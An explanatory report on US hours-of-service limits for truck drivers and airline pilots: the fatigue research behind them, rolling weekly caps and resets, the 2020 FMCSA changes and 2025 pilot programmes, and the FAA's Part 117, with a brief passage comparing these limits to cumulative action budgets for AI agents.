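# Hours-of-service limits, rest resets and electronic logging devices, and what they suggest for budgets on AI agents

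## Why drivers' and pilots' working hours are limited

Hours-of-service rules are legal limits on how long a commercial driver may drive and work before resting. In the United States, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) writes and enforces them for trucks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has separate rules for airline pilots. Both agencies cap the hours in a single shift and the running total over a longer period, about a week for truck drivers and up to a year for pilots.

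The caps on longer periods, such as a week, exist because fatigue accumulates. Ten hours of driving may be safe enough on Monday but not on Friday, when the driver may have slept too little for four nights. Both days look the same in a logbook, so an inspector who judged each hour, or even each shift, separately would pass them all.

### Time on task, time awake and sleep debt

The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the rule behind the present limits for airline pilots, lists the main causes of fatigue. The argument for capping hours depends mainly on three of them.

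Time on task is how long a person has worked without a break. Time awake is how long it has been since the person's last main sleep ended. The two can differ widely. A driver who gets up at six in the morning, waits all day for a load and sets off at eight in the evening has been awake for fourteen hours but has not yet driven. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2010), the proposal that preceded the rule, set the danger point at 17 hours awake. The final text refers only to "a long period of time".

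Sleep debt is how far a person's total sleep over the past several days falls short of eight hours a night. Four nights of six hours leave a debt of eight hours, and the FAA treated anything above that as a warning sign in its proposal. The body clock governs both how tired a person feels and how well sleep reduces the debt. Fatigue is most likely, and worst, between 2 and 6 a.m., and sleep during those hours restores the most. Someone who works nights and sleeps days therefore works when fatigue is worst and sleeps when sleep is less restorative.

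A coffee stop interrupts time on task, but only sleep reduces sleep debt. According to the FAA, clearing an eight-hour debt does not take eight extra hours of sleep, but the average person needs more than nine hours a night while recovering, including at least one proper night's sleep.

These causes also compound. Belhout, Poudevigne and colleagues (2026), in *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, followed 32 volunteers in their ordinary lives for seven weeks. One group slept about six hours on weeknights and caught up at weekends, while a control group slept nearly seven and a half hours all week. On Monday and Friday mornings everyone did a 30-minute reaction test. Both groups had woken at about the same time, so time awake could not explain a difference between them. On Mondays the groups performed alike, and everyone slowed as the test went on. On Fridays the short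 sleepers started level with the controls but slowed markedly by the last ten minutes, while the controls held steady. A ten-minute test would have missed this difference. The sample is small and the volunteers chose their own sleeping habits, so something else about the short sleepers may explain the result. Still, it fits the pattern that the case for a weekly cap relies on, in which sleep debt shows only after someone has been working for a while.

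Whether two good nights are enough for recovery, as the Monday result might suggest, depends on the size of the sleep debt and on what is measured. The review *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment by Banks and colleagues, who allowed people four hours in bed for five nights and then a single recovery night of zero to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better people could stay awake and the more mental work they completed. Sustained attention, which is most of what driving requires, did not follow the same pattern.

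Evidence from truck drivers is less consistent. *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016), a report by a panel of the US National Academies, reviews it. In a field study of 80 long-haul drivers in the United States and Canada, time of day had the strongest influence on drowsiness, and the number of hours driven in daylight predicted little. The study's four schedules differed in several ways at once, which makes them hard to compare. But in an older study of crashes on interstate highways in Washington State, Jones and Stein found the risk of a crash 1.8 times higher for drivers more than eight hours into their driving than for those with two hours or less. They compared each crashed truck with others passing the same spot at the same time of day a week later, so night driving is unlikely to explain the gap. However, their figures for hours driven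 came from logbooks, which drivers had reasons to falsify. Time on task probably does raise the risk by itself, but nobody has a firm figure for how much.

### Hours as a stand-in for fatigue

Inspectors have no roadside test for tiredness comparable to the breath test for alcohol. Evidence of fatigue is thin even after a fatal crash, when there is time to investigate. The National Academies panel notes that police investigators are seldom trained to recognise fatigue after the event, and hesitate to record it because they may have to defend the finding in court.

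So regulators count hours instead, because hours are visible and two observers can in principle agree on them. In 2010 the FAA proposed a more direct check, which would have made airlines judge for themselves whether each pilot was fit for duty, but it dropped the idea, along with some others, as too costly or impractical.

Working hours are an imperfect stand-in for fatigue. People tire at different rates, so some drivers must stop while still fresh, while others are exhausted before they reach the limit. FMCSA (2003), in the preamble to its rewrite of the truck rules, conceded that it has no control over how drivers spend their time off, and that some will use it for long commutes or a second job. An inspector can check only whether drivers had time to sleep, not whether they slept.

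The old truck rules allowed a worse schedule, in which a driver drove for ten hours, took eight off and started again. On this 18-hour cycle, a driver who set out at 8 a.m. on Monday could set out again at 2 a.m. on Tuesday and at 8 p.m. the same day. The driver's bedtime moved six hours earlier each time, and the eight hours off also had to cover travel to and from wherever the driver slept.

### The estimate of 196 to 585 deaths a year

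In that same preamble, FMCSA estimated that drowsy, tired or fatigued drivers of freight vehicles would still cause between 196 and 585 deaths each year if every driver and carrier (a company, or a self-employed driver, that operates trucks) fully obeyed the old limits.

FMCSA began its calculation with 5,346 deaths a year in truck crashes. It excluded the parts of long-haul trucking that the new rule would affect least, such as trucks with two drivers taking turns, which left 4,863. To estimate the share due to fatigue, it used police reports in the federal database of fatal crashes. These cited fatigue in 7.25 percent of cases, averaged over 1997 to 2000, and inattention in another 4.33 percent. A study of local drivers had attributed 20.8 percent of inattention crashes to fatigue, so the agency added 0.9 percentage points, for a total of 8.15 percent, or 396 deaths a year.

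That estimate reflects how drivers actually behaved, and a survey suggested that about 8 percent of long-haul driving hours broke the limits. To estimate the effect of full compliance, the agency's analysts built a chain of models. They drew up sample work schedules, estimated how many drivers followed each, and converted hours on duty into hours of sleep, sleep into alertness, and alertness into crash risk, using a laboratory study on a driving simulator for the last step. They then scaled the result to match the real-world share of fatigue crashes. Because that share was disputed (the American Trucking Associations argued for 4 to 5 percent, some safety groups for 15), they repeated the calculation at 5 and 15 percent.

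| Assumed share of crashes due to fatigue | Deaths a year, drivers as they behaved | Old limits obeyed in full | 2003 limits obeyed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 243 | 196 | 171 |
| 8.15% | 396 | 318 | 278 |
| 15% | 729 | 584 | 510 |

Under the central assumption, full compliance with the old limits would have prevented 79 of the 396 deaths, or about a fifth, and the rest would have happened within legal hours. Full compliance with the 2003 limits would have prevented another 40 deaths. These gains are modest, but they might have been larger if the model had included time on task as a separate effect. FMCSA left it out because it could not quantify the effect for very long hours of driving.

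The range is wide almost entirely because of fatigue's assumed share of crashes, and the evidence for that share is weak. The National Academies panel cites three figures. The first, from the same police-based database, is 1.5 percent of fatal truck crashes in 2013. The second is 13 percent, from a federal study that investigated 963 serious truck crashes in depth, but that study found only that a driver was fatigued, not that fatigue caused the crash. The third is 31 percent, from a study of 182 crashes that killed the truck driver. The panel concluded that no reliable estimate was possible, though the introduction to the same volume repeats a figure of up to 20 percent. FMCSA had told Congress that only nine large trucks had fatigue-related crashes in the eleventh hour of driving between 1991 and 2002. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, replied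 that drivers and carriers had reported the hours in those data themselves, and that the fatigue data came from police reports, which cannot reliably show fatigue (IIHS 2008).

Fatigue is still clearly dangerous. But regulators limited working hours to control it because they could count hours and had no way to measure fatigue itself, and they had only a rough idea of how much harm it caused.

### From the 1930s to the 2003 rewrite

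The Interstate Commerce Commission issued the first federal truck rules under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Levinson (2023), in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, quotes the commission's reasoning from 1937 that nobody can drive safely without the chance of "approximately 8 hours sleep in 24". A limit of ten hours' driving followed in 1939. According to the history in FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2005), little then changed until 2003, except for one important change in 1962. Until then, the commission had counted hours by the day, from noon to noon or midnight to midnight, and a driver could be on duty for no more than 15 hours in each. In 1962 it dropped the fixed day and let any eight hours off duty restart the count. The cap on driving was still ten hours, but a driver could now drive for ten hours, take eight off and start again, in an 18-hour cycle.

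Congress ordered a review of the limits in 1995, and a proposal in 2000 drew more than 53,000 comments, mostly hostile. The 2003 rule lengthened the daily rest from eight hours to ten, allowed an extra hour of driving, stopped drivers from using breaks to extend the working day, and let them reset their weekly total with a 34-hour rest. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2004 because FMCSA had not considered its effect on drivers' own health. Congress kept it in force in the meantime, and in 2005 FMCSA readopted the main limits with a longer justification.

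Aviation's limits developed separately from drivers' limits, and more slowly. The FAA set up a working group in 1992 and proposed new rules in 1995, but the industry strongly opposed them and the FAA formally withdrew the proposal in 2009. Meanwhile, crashes kept drawing attention to fatigue. In October 2004 a commuter flight crashed short of the runway at Kirksville, Missouri, killing 13 people, and federal investigators concluded that fatigue had probably contributed. They pointed to poor overnight rest, an early start, the number of flights that day and the length of the day, none of which looks alarming alone. In 2010 Congress set a deadline for new rules. The old rules had in effect allowed 16 hours of duty at any time of day or night; under the 2012 rule, the maximum depends on when the pilot starts and how many flights the day contains. The FAA excluded all-cargo flights, although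 cargo pilots tire like any others, after estimating that including them would cost $306 million and that preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth no more than about $33 million.

### The parts of a limit, and budgets for AI agents

Any system for limiting working hours needs a cap, a counting period, a rule for giving hours back, a record and an inspector. In the weekly limit for many truck drivers, the cap is 60 hours on duty and the counting period is any seven consecutive days. Hours come back as old days drop out of the count, or all at once after a long enough rest. The record is the driver's log, which an officer inspects at the roadside or in the carrier's office. Without a counting period, a driver who reached 60 hours could never drive again. Without a trustworthy record, the cap can't be enforced. This is a persistent problem in trucking because the drivers who fill in the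 logs are often paid by the mile, and false logs have been common.

The same design is appealing for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running code or sending messages, sometimes for hours or days. An action budget caps the total that an agent may use or put at risk across all its actions, such as the amount of money it spends or the number of files it deletes. Like a weekly limit on driving, it is useful because each step may be small enough to approve even when the total is too large.

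The comparison between these rules and budgets for AI agents is an inference, and it has a major weakness. Regulators wrote the transport rules for people, who recover when they sleep. An agent does not sleep, and a pause does not restore the money it has spent or the files it has lost. Any lessons from hours-of-service rules would have to address when, if ever, a spent budget should refill and who should measure what the agent has used.

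## Daily and weekly limits for truck drivers

A driver who carries goods in the United States works under four limits. Each working day, the driver may drive for at most 11 hours, must do so within a 14-hour window, and must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. The fourth limit caps on-duty time at 60 hours in 7 days or 70 hours in 8, counting all working time, including driving, loading, waiting and inspection. A driver who reaches any of these limits must stop driving.

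### The daily limits

After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a driver may drive for up to 11 hours. Only time at the wheel counts, so the limit caps time on task but not the length of the working day. Under this limit alone, a driver could drive for 5 hours, load freight for 8 and drive for another 6, finishing 19 hours after starting.

Truck drivers must do all their driving within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty, then take 10 consecutive hours off before driving again, according to FMCSA's *Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers To Pause Their 14-Hour Driving Window* (2025). This 14-hour window keeps running through meals, naps and waits at a warehouse. A driver who comes on duty at 6 a.m. may not drive after 8 p.m. but may still unload and do paperwork.

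Of the truck rules, the window comes closest to limiting time awake, but only loosely, because it starts when the driver comes on duty rather than when the driver wakes up. A driver who got up at 6 a.m. and reported for work at 8 p.m. could still be driving at 7:30 the next morning, more than 25 hours after waking, without exceeding any of the four limits.

After 8 hours of driving without a break of at least 30 minutes, a driver must take one before driving again. Any activity other than driving counts as a break, including loading. Without this rule, a driver could drive all 11 hours in one stretch, because neither the 11-hour limit nor the window requires a break.

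Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m., loads until 9 and then drives until 5 p.m., when a 30-minute break is due. The driver can then drive from 5:30 until the 14-hour window closes at 8 p.m., which leaves half an hour of the 11 driving hours unused. If loading had taken until noon, the driver could have driven only from noon to 8 p.m., or 8 hours instead of 10.5. Truckers call long waits like this detention time, and they are central to the argument over the 14-hour window.

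A driver who uses the whole 14-hour window and then takes 10 hours off keeps to a 24-hour day, but one who finishes sooner can start earlier the next day. FMCSA gives the example of a driver who does no work other than driving, and who drives for 8 hours, takes a half-hour break, drives for 3 more hours and then takes 10 hours off. That cycle takes 21.5 hours, so a driver who starts at 8 a.m. on Monday can start at 5:30 a.m. on Tuesday and 3 a.m. on Wednesday. The old rules allowed an 18-hour cycle, which shifted start times even more.

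### The weekly cap and the rolling sum

A weekly cap prevents drivers from being on duty for 14 hours every day, or 98 hours a week, which the daily limits alone would allow. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) prohibits anyone from driving a goods vehicle after 60 hours on duty in any 7 consecutive days or, if the carrier runs trucks every day of the week, after 70 hours in any 8. Work for every carrier counts towards the total, so a driver can't get more hours by changing employers midweek.

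A driver who has reached the 70-hour cap may not drive but may still do other work, such as paperwork or loading trailers. Those hours count toward the total, so they delay the driver's return to the road.

For the 70-hour version, the sum is:

hours left today = 70 − (on-duty hours today + on-duty hours on the previous seven days)

The 60-hour version is the same except that it starts from 60 hours and covers the previous six days. Both are rolling windows, so the counting period always ends at the present moment.

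A driver might return from a holiday with no hours logged and then work 10, 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 and 10 hours.

| Day | Hours left at the start | Day that has just dropped out | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | none | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | none | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | none | 11 |
| 4 | 39 | none | 9 |
| 5 | 30 | none | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | none | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | none | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | day 1 (10 hours) | 10 |
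| 10 | 10 | day 2 (10 hours) | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | day 3 (11 hours) | 11 |

On day 8, the previous seven days add up to 70 hours, so the driver has 0 hours left and may not drive. On day 9, day 1 drops out of the total and the driver gets its 10 hours back. The table leaves out the 34-hour restart, which would restore all 70 hours if day 8 and the nights on either side of it gave the driver 34 consecutive hours off.

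Once the total has reached the cap, each new day frees the hours the driver worked eight days earlier. A light day therefore causes a shortage later. The day off on day 8 frees no hours on day 16, so a driver who has used every available hour in between must stop again. The long-run average is 70 divided by 8, or 8.75 hours a day, and a driver who worked no more than that each day would never run out.

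A driver also regains hours as old ones drop out of the total, whether or not the driver has recovered. From day 9 to day 15, this driver can work seven days in a row with no more than a night's rest between them. If the driver had spent 8 hours of day 8 loading trailers, day 1's hours would still have dropped out on day 9, but the driver would have had only 2 hours left for driving.

### Provisions that pause or stretch the clocks

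Many long-haul trucks have a bunk in the cab, which the rules call a sleeper berth. A driver with a berth may take the 10 hours off in two parts. One must be at least 7 consecutive hours in the berth, and the other at least 2 consecutive hours in the berth or off duty elsewhere. The two parts must total at least 10 hours, so a driver can choose 7 and 3, 8 and 2, or anything in between. Neither part counts against the 14-hour window.

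A split rest restores only part of a shift at a time. According to FMCSA's *Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers To Split Sleeper Berth Time* (2025), the driving just before and just after each part of the rest must total no more than 11 hours, and the same stretch must fit within the 14-hour window. A driver might start at 6 a.m., drive for 5 hours, take 3 hours off, drive for 6 more until 8 p.m. and sleep in the berth until 3 a.m. The rest totals 10 hours, but the 6 hours of driving between its two parts still count toward the 11-hour limit, so at 3 a.m. the driver can drive for only 5 more hours before resting again.

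When a driver runs into unforeseeable bad weather or unusual traffic, the driving limit and the window can each be extended by up to 2 hours, to a maximum of 13 and 16 hours. The longer window allows the driver to park until a storm passes. The earlier version of the exception extended only the driving limit, so time spent parked still counted against the 14-hour window, and FMCSA (2020) assumed that drivers tended to keep driving through the weather.

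The short-haul exception mainly reduces paperwork for drivers who stay within 150 air-miles (about 173 ordinary miles) of their base and return within 14 hours. They do not need the 30-minute break, and the carrier's record of their start and finish times replaces the detailed log. Some drivers who normally end the day where they began may also use a 16-hour window about once a week.

FMCSA's guidance lets a driver who has finished work use the truck for personal trips, such as going from a truck stop to a restaurant, and log the time as off duty. These trips don't count toward the 11-hour driving limit or the weekly total, so some drivers hide working hours by logging them as personal trips. The trips don't pause the 14-hour window, because off-duty time generally doesn't.

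### What the 2020 rule changed

Several of these provisions took their present form in September 2020.

| Provision | Before | Since September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute break | Due 8 hours after the last break, driving or not; had to be off duty | Due after 8 hours of driving; any time not driving counts |
| Split sleeper berth | At least 8 hours in the berth plus at least 2 more; the shorter part used up the window | At least 7 hours in the berth and 10 in total; neither part uses up the window |
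| Adverse conditions | 2 more hours of driving, same window | 2 more hours of driving and of window |
| Short haul | 100 air-miles, 12-hour day | 150 air-miles, 14-hour day |

Pressure for the changes grew when electronic logging devices (ELDs), which record driving time automatically from the truck's engine, made the limits harder to evade. Members of Congress and trucking groups asked FMCSA to loosen the limits. In February 2018 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents self-employed truckers, petitioned to let drivers pause the 14-hour window with a break of up to 3 hours. It also wanted to abolish the 30-minute break because that break forced drivers to stop when they were not tired.

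Another group, TruckerNation, wanted the 14 hours to count only on-duty time. Bus drivers already have such a limit. They may not drive after 15 hours on duty, and FMCSA's summary card *Hours-of-Service (HOS) Regulations* (2013) notes that off-duty time does not count towards the 15. A third proposal, from the United States Transportation Alliance, would have raised the weekly cap to 80 hours and let drivers reset it with 24 hours off.

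FMCSA kept the 11-hour driving limit and argued that its changes would therefore not increase fatigue, since drivers would drive the same amount at better times. It estimated that the new break rule would save $2.8 billion over ten years, and that the whole rule would save about $277 million a year after training costs and discounting at 3 percent. FMCSA could not quantify the effects of the other three changes because it could not predict how drivers would use them.

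The safety argument holds for total driving time but is weaker for time awake. When a 3-hour afternoon rest no longer counts against the window, a driver can drive later in the evening than before. Whether this is more dangerous depends on whether the driver slept during the rest.

FMCSA had also proposed letting drivers pause the window once a shift by going off duty for between 30 minutes and 3 hours, but it left this out of the final rule. Many commenters feared that carriers, shippers or receivers would press drivers to take the pause when it suited the business rather than when the drivers needed rest.

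### The pilot programmes

FMCSA is now preparing to test the pause and more flexible sleeper splits. It has proposed trials of both before but ran neither. Two trucking associations asked for a trial of flexible splits in 2013, and FMCSA proposed one in 2017. It dropped that trial because it considered the evidence for a 7/3 split good enough to put straight into the 2020 rule. It asked the public for data on 6/4 and 5/5 splits but received none. It proposed a trial of the pause in September 2020 but never began it.

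The present programmes date from 2025. In the Split Duty Period programme, a driver may pause the window once a shift for 30 minutes to 3 hours, which extends it to as much as 17 hours. The driver may spend the pause off duty, in the berth, or on duty at a place where they are picking up or delivering cargo. The earlier proposals did not allow the on-duty option. The Flexible Sleeper Berth programme cuts the minimum long rest in the berth from 7 hours to 5, which permits 6/4 and 5/5 splits. Drivers in both programmes must still obey the 11-hour limit and the weekly cap. On-duty waiting during a pause counts towards the 60 or 70 hours, but off-duty time does not.

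Each programme will follow about 256 drivers for four months, one under the present rules and three under the exemption, so that researchers can compare each driver's results under both. The drivers will wear a wrist device that estimates their sleep, rate their own sleepiness and take a three-minute reaction test every day. Researchers will also collect electronic logs, inspection results and crash records. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute is gathering the data, according to Gallagher in *Feds offering truck drivers $600 to pre-test pilot programs*. The 2025 notices include a promise that the logs will go to the researchers and not to FMCSA, which will not use them to penalise anyone. Without that promise, drivers would have a reason to falsify the data.

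Only eighteen drivers have tried the arrangements so far. FMCSA (2026) reports that nine drivers from three carriers pre-tested each programme for six weeks between April and July 2026. The agency is reviewing the results and plans a full launch in 2027. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* describes two further notices, of 6 and 7 October 2026, which set out the data FMCSA intends to collect and invite comments until 7 December.

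The trials should provide good evidence about sleep but will provide much less about crashes. FMCSA calculated that 175 drivers would be enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the two conditions, and it chose 256 to detect smaller differences. Three months from each of 256 drivers amounts to only 64 years of driving per programme, and FMCSA itself expects to learn about crashes from case studies, not statistics.

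Another weakness is that the reaction test lasts only three minutes, so it could miss the kind of fatigue that Belhout and colleagues saw only late in a much longer test, although the wrist devices would still record the lost sleep.

The choice of participants may also make the pause look safer than it is. Carriers cannot take part if they have an unsatisfactory safety rating, recent enforcement actions or an above-average rate of out-of-service orders, which inspectors issue to bar a driver or truck from continuing. Carriers that would push drivers hardest are probably more common among those excluded, so a good result would not show that the pause is safe across the industry.

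### The dispute over flexibility

Drivers' groups object that a fixed 14-hour window discourages rest. A driver who feels tired at 2 p.m. and sleeps for two hours loses two hours of the window, and so has a reason to keep going. In Land Line's *OOIDA backs hours-of-service provisions, but says drivers must be in charge* (2026), OOIDA's president, Todd Spencer, argues that pausing the window would let drivers rest or sit out congestion without racing to "beat the 14-hour clock". On split sleep, he points out that not everyone can sleep for 7 or 8 hours at a time. Individual drivers also complain that the rules are rigid. Land Line's *Truckers to FMCSA* quotes Maie Lee, who was an hour from home but could not drive there because of the 10-hour rest rule.

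Safety groups object that the trial would lengthen the working day. According to FreightWaves' *Safety group opposes extending truckers’ workday*, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told FMCSA that no evidence shows that extending the day from 14 hours to 17 would reduce unreasonable waits. It called the trial a "dangerous and misguided initiative" and urged the agency to study detention time directly. The group also joined the Truck Safety Coalition and others in a letter against 13 bills in Congress, two of which concern exemptions from the hours limits for farm hauliers, according to Land Line's *Safety groups call out more than a dozen trucking bills* (2026).

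FMCSA defends the pause by comparing two drivers. The first drives for 8 hours, does 6 hours of other work and takes 10 hours off. The second does the same but also takes a 3-hour pause, which allows 3 more hours of driving before the rest. Both reach the 70-hour cap at the same time, five days after they began, and FMCSA concludes that the main difference is the second driver's freedom to arrange the hours.

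The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how long and when each driver drove. By then the first driver has driven 40 hours and the second 46, 12 of them after the fourteenth hour of a shift. The weekly cap doesn't reflect this because it counts an hour of driving the same as an hour at a loading dock.

FMCSA also notes that the rules already allow some drivers a 16-hour window, and that 17 hours does not exceed the maximum in the research it has relied on before. But drivers are awake for some time before they come on duty, so anyone who used the full 17 hours without a nap would be awake past the 17-hour mark that the FAA treated as the danger point in its 2010 proposal for pilots.

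The agency also makes a stronger argument, that bodies generally adapt better to later starts than to earlier ones. A driver who always took the longest pause would start 3 hours later each day, while the present rules let a driver start 2.5 hours earlier each day.

The evidence on split sleep is more direct, though it conflicts. FMCSA describes a laboratory study it sponsored, in which 53 healthy people worked a simulated five-day week. Those who slept at night averaged 8.4 hours of sleep, those on a 5/5 split about 7.2, and those who slept only by day 6.4. Performance on mental tests and in a driving simulator did not differ between the groups. A split therefore seems better than a single daytime sleep, at least in a quiet laboratory, but gives less sleep than a full night.

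Older studies of real crashes, however, by the National Transportation Safety Board in 1995 and by Hertz at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the 1980s, linked split rest in the berth to a higher risk of death. FMCSA thinks such findings may be outdated and relies partly on a 2008 review published by the American Trucking Associations, one of the two groups that asked for the trial. The crash studies cannot easily separate the effect of splitting rest from the effect of the kinds of trips on which drivers do it. The laboratory study avoids that problem but leaves out the noise and interruptions of sleeping at a truck stop. A trial with working drivers is a reasonable way to reduce the uncertainty.

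Both sides agree that someone other than the driver may end up deciding when to use the pause. OOIDA supports the trials but warns that carriers and shippers could force drivers to use the pause to cover slow loading. It considers the existing ways to report coercion inadequate and has asked FMCSA to add anonymous reporting to the trial's phone app. FMCSA says it will watch for such pressure and record how much of the pause drivers spend waiting at docks.

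At present, a 3-hour wait can cause a driver to miss the next delivery, which gives the driver and the carrier a reason to complain to the warehouse. With the pause, the driver could still make the delivery by working later into the night, and the warehouse would have less reason to hurry.

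## Cumulative limits for airline pilots

Pilots on US passenger airlines have four running totals to watch, compared with one for truck drivers. The limits are in Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, which took effect in January 2014, and they cover flight time and flight duty periods. Flight time is the time a pilot spends at the controls. A flight duty period runs from when a pilot reports for a flight until the aircraft is parked after the last one. It includes waits between flights and any training or office work that the airline assigns before a flight without a proper rest in between.

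### The Colgan Air crash

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air commuter flight from Newark stalled and crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The first officer had commuted overnight from Seattle, and the captain had spent the night in the crew room at Newark. The FAA points out that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not name fatigue as a cause of the crash, although the board recommended action on pilot fatigue.

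The victims' families campaigned for tighter rules, and the government moved quickly after years of delay. In June 2009 the FAA set up a committee of pilots, airlines and scientists. In August 2010 Congress gave the agency 180 days to publish a proposal and a year to finish the rule. The FAA published the final rule in January 2012.

The new caps on hours would not have counted either pilot's journey to work, because Part 117 counts only tasks that the airline requires. It addresses a bad commute only through a general duty to report for work rested.

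### Four caps at once

eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* (2026), from the government's online copy of the regulations, gives the four caps. All of them are rolling windows.

| What the cap counts | Limit | Period | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight duty | 60 hours | any 168 hours (7 days) | 60 hours |
| Flight duty | 190 hours | any 672 hours (28 days) | 47.5 hours |
| Flight time | 100 hours | any 672 hours (28 days) | 25 hours |
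| Flight time | 1,000 hours | any 365 days | about 19 hours |

The shorter caps limit how many hours a pilot can work in a busy spell, and the longer ones limit how long the spell can last. A pilot could do 60 hours of flight duty a week for three weeks, but that would leave only 10 hours for the fourth. A pilot who flew 100 hours in every 28 days would reach 1,000 hours after 280 days and could not fly for another 85 days, until the first day's hours dropped out of the total.

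Airlines and manufacturers questioned whether the longer caps had anything to do with fatigue. Boeing argued that no evidence links an event 672 hours ago to a pilot's alertness now. The Southwest pilots' union doubted that someone who had safely flown 100 hours a month for ten months would be too tired in the eleventh. The FAA had little research to offer in reply. It had enforced caps of 100 hours a month and 1,000 hours a year for over four decades, and it considered the resulting average of about 83 hours a month safe. It knew of no data showing that a higher average would be safe. It could have set a flat limit of 83 hours a month, but that would have stopped airlines from scheduling extra flying in peak months.

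The FAA said that without the caps on flight time it would have had to cut the flight-duty caps drastically, because pilots could otherwise fly far more than 100 hours within 190 hours of duty.

The FAA had also proposed caps on all duty, including office work, but dropped them. The agency reasoned that desk work tires a pilot in flight only if no rest separates the two, and in that case the hours already count as flight duty. A pilot who spends three days in the office and sleeps each night therefore uses none of the 60 hours, whereas a truck driver's weekly total would include all three days.

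Flying for a second airline counts toward a pilot's cumulative limits, but private flying does not. Two carriers objected that they could not be responsible for flights they had not assigned, but the FAA held that pilots tire just as much whoever employs them. It expects pilots to tell each employer about their work for the other.

### The daily maximum

Within these totals, each flight duty period has its own maximum. These are some of the limits, in hours, for a crew with no spare pilots, from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* (2026).

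| Start time | 1 flight | 3 flights | 5 flights | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5:00–5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 7:00–11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 1:00–4:59 p.m. | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 5:00–9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 11:00–11:59 p.m. | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Start times follow the pilot's body clock. A pilot who has not adjusted to a new time zone uses the local time of the last place they were adjusted to, and their permitted duty period is half an hour shorter. Extra flights also shorten the duty period, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding and dangerous parts of the job. A separate cap limits flight time to 8 or 9 hours a day, depending on the start time. With extra pilots and somewhere to sleep on board, the maximum duty period is between 13 and 19 hours.

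In arguing for shorter workdays, the FAA relied on a review of accidents across many jobs and a 2003 study of pilots. The review found that the risk of an accident in the twelfth hour of a shift was more than double the risk in the eighth. The study found that duty periods of 13 hours or more were over five and a half times as common among pilots who had accidents as among pilots generally. The FAA acknowledged, however, that research on truck drivers had found a slower rise in risk.

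Pilots can also pause their duty clock, but on much stricter terms than FMCSA is testing for truckers. Time in a proper sleeping room on the ground does not count as flight duty if the break lasts at least 3 hours, falls between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and comes after the first flight. The airline must schedule the break before the duty period begins and may not cut it short. Duty and break together may not exceed 14 hours.

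The 3-hour minimum came from a computer model that predicts alertness on a scale of 0 to 100, where 77 roughly matches the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. Over five nights of work, the predicted score stayed above 77 only when breaks lasted at least 3 hours. The FAA required breaks to be scheduled in advance so that pilots could judge at the start whether they were fit for the whole shift, and so that they wouldn't drink coffee 20 minutes before an unexpected chance to sleep. An airline therefore can't use the pause to absorb a delay, as drivers' groups fear carriers and shippers will do with the trucking version.

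### Rest that does not clear the totals

Before each flight duty period, a pilot must have at least 10 consecutive hours off, including an opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022) also bars pilots from starting a flight duty period or going on reserve unless they have had at least 30 consecutive hours free from all duty in the past 168. A pilot who comes home after more than a week away on trips that crossed more than 60 degrees of longitude must have 56 hours off, spanning three nights.

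The 30-hour rest is compulsory, but it does not reduce a pilot's cumulative hours, whereas 34 hours off resets a truck driver's to zero. A pilot who has done 60 hours of flight duty in each of the past three weeks and 10 in the first two days of the fourth has reached 190 hours and has none left. The total stays at 190 after 30 hours off, or even three days, and falls only when the hours from the start of the first week pass out of the 28-day window.

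Part 117 requires pilots both to be rested and to have hours available. A pilot with plenty of hours left under all four caps still may not start work if the past week contained no 30-hour break.

This is stricter than a reset, and some of that strictness probably has little to do with fatigue. If two or three good nights fully restore a pilot, a ban that lasts another few days protects nobody. But the regulator does not have to know how much rest clears a month's fatigue, and the sleep research in the first section found no simple answer to that. The limit also stops an airline from keeping a pilot at 60 hours a week indefinitely with a series of minimum rests.

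### Calendar months and rolling windows

The older rules for domestic flights cap flight time at 100 hours in a calendar month and 1,000 in a calendar year. eCFR's *Flight Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2026) also limits pilots to 30 flight hours in any 7 consecutive days and 8 flight hours between rest periods, and requires a day off every week.

The hours counted toward a calendar-month cap reset to zero at the end of each month, however recently the pilot flew. Without the 30-hour weekly limit, a pilot who had barely flown until mid-March could have flown 8 hours a day, six days a week, for the last two weeks of March and the first two of April. This would have been legal because it adds up to only 96 hours in each month, even though it totals 192 hours in 28 days.

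The weekly limit prevented most of this, because a pilot held to 30 hours in any 7 days could fly at most 120 hours in four weeks, wherever the month ended. The rolling cap of 100 hours in any 672 hours (four weeks) therefore removed at most 20 of the hours that the two older limits allowed. Pilots could also bunch their hours around New Year. A pilot who flew 100 hours a month from March to the following October would have logged 1,000 hours in each calendar year but 1,200 in the 12 months from March to February.

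Boeing and the airline Allegiant wanted to keep calendar periods because they were easier for pilots to follow and airlines would not have to change their scheduling systems. The FAA replied that months vary from 28 to 31 days, that one airline's day might start at midnight and another's at 9 a.m., and that any modern spreadsheet can add up consecutive hours. It made an exception for the annual cap, which it left in days because the number of hours would be unwieldy.

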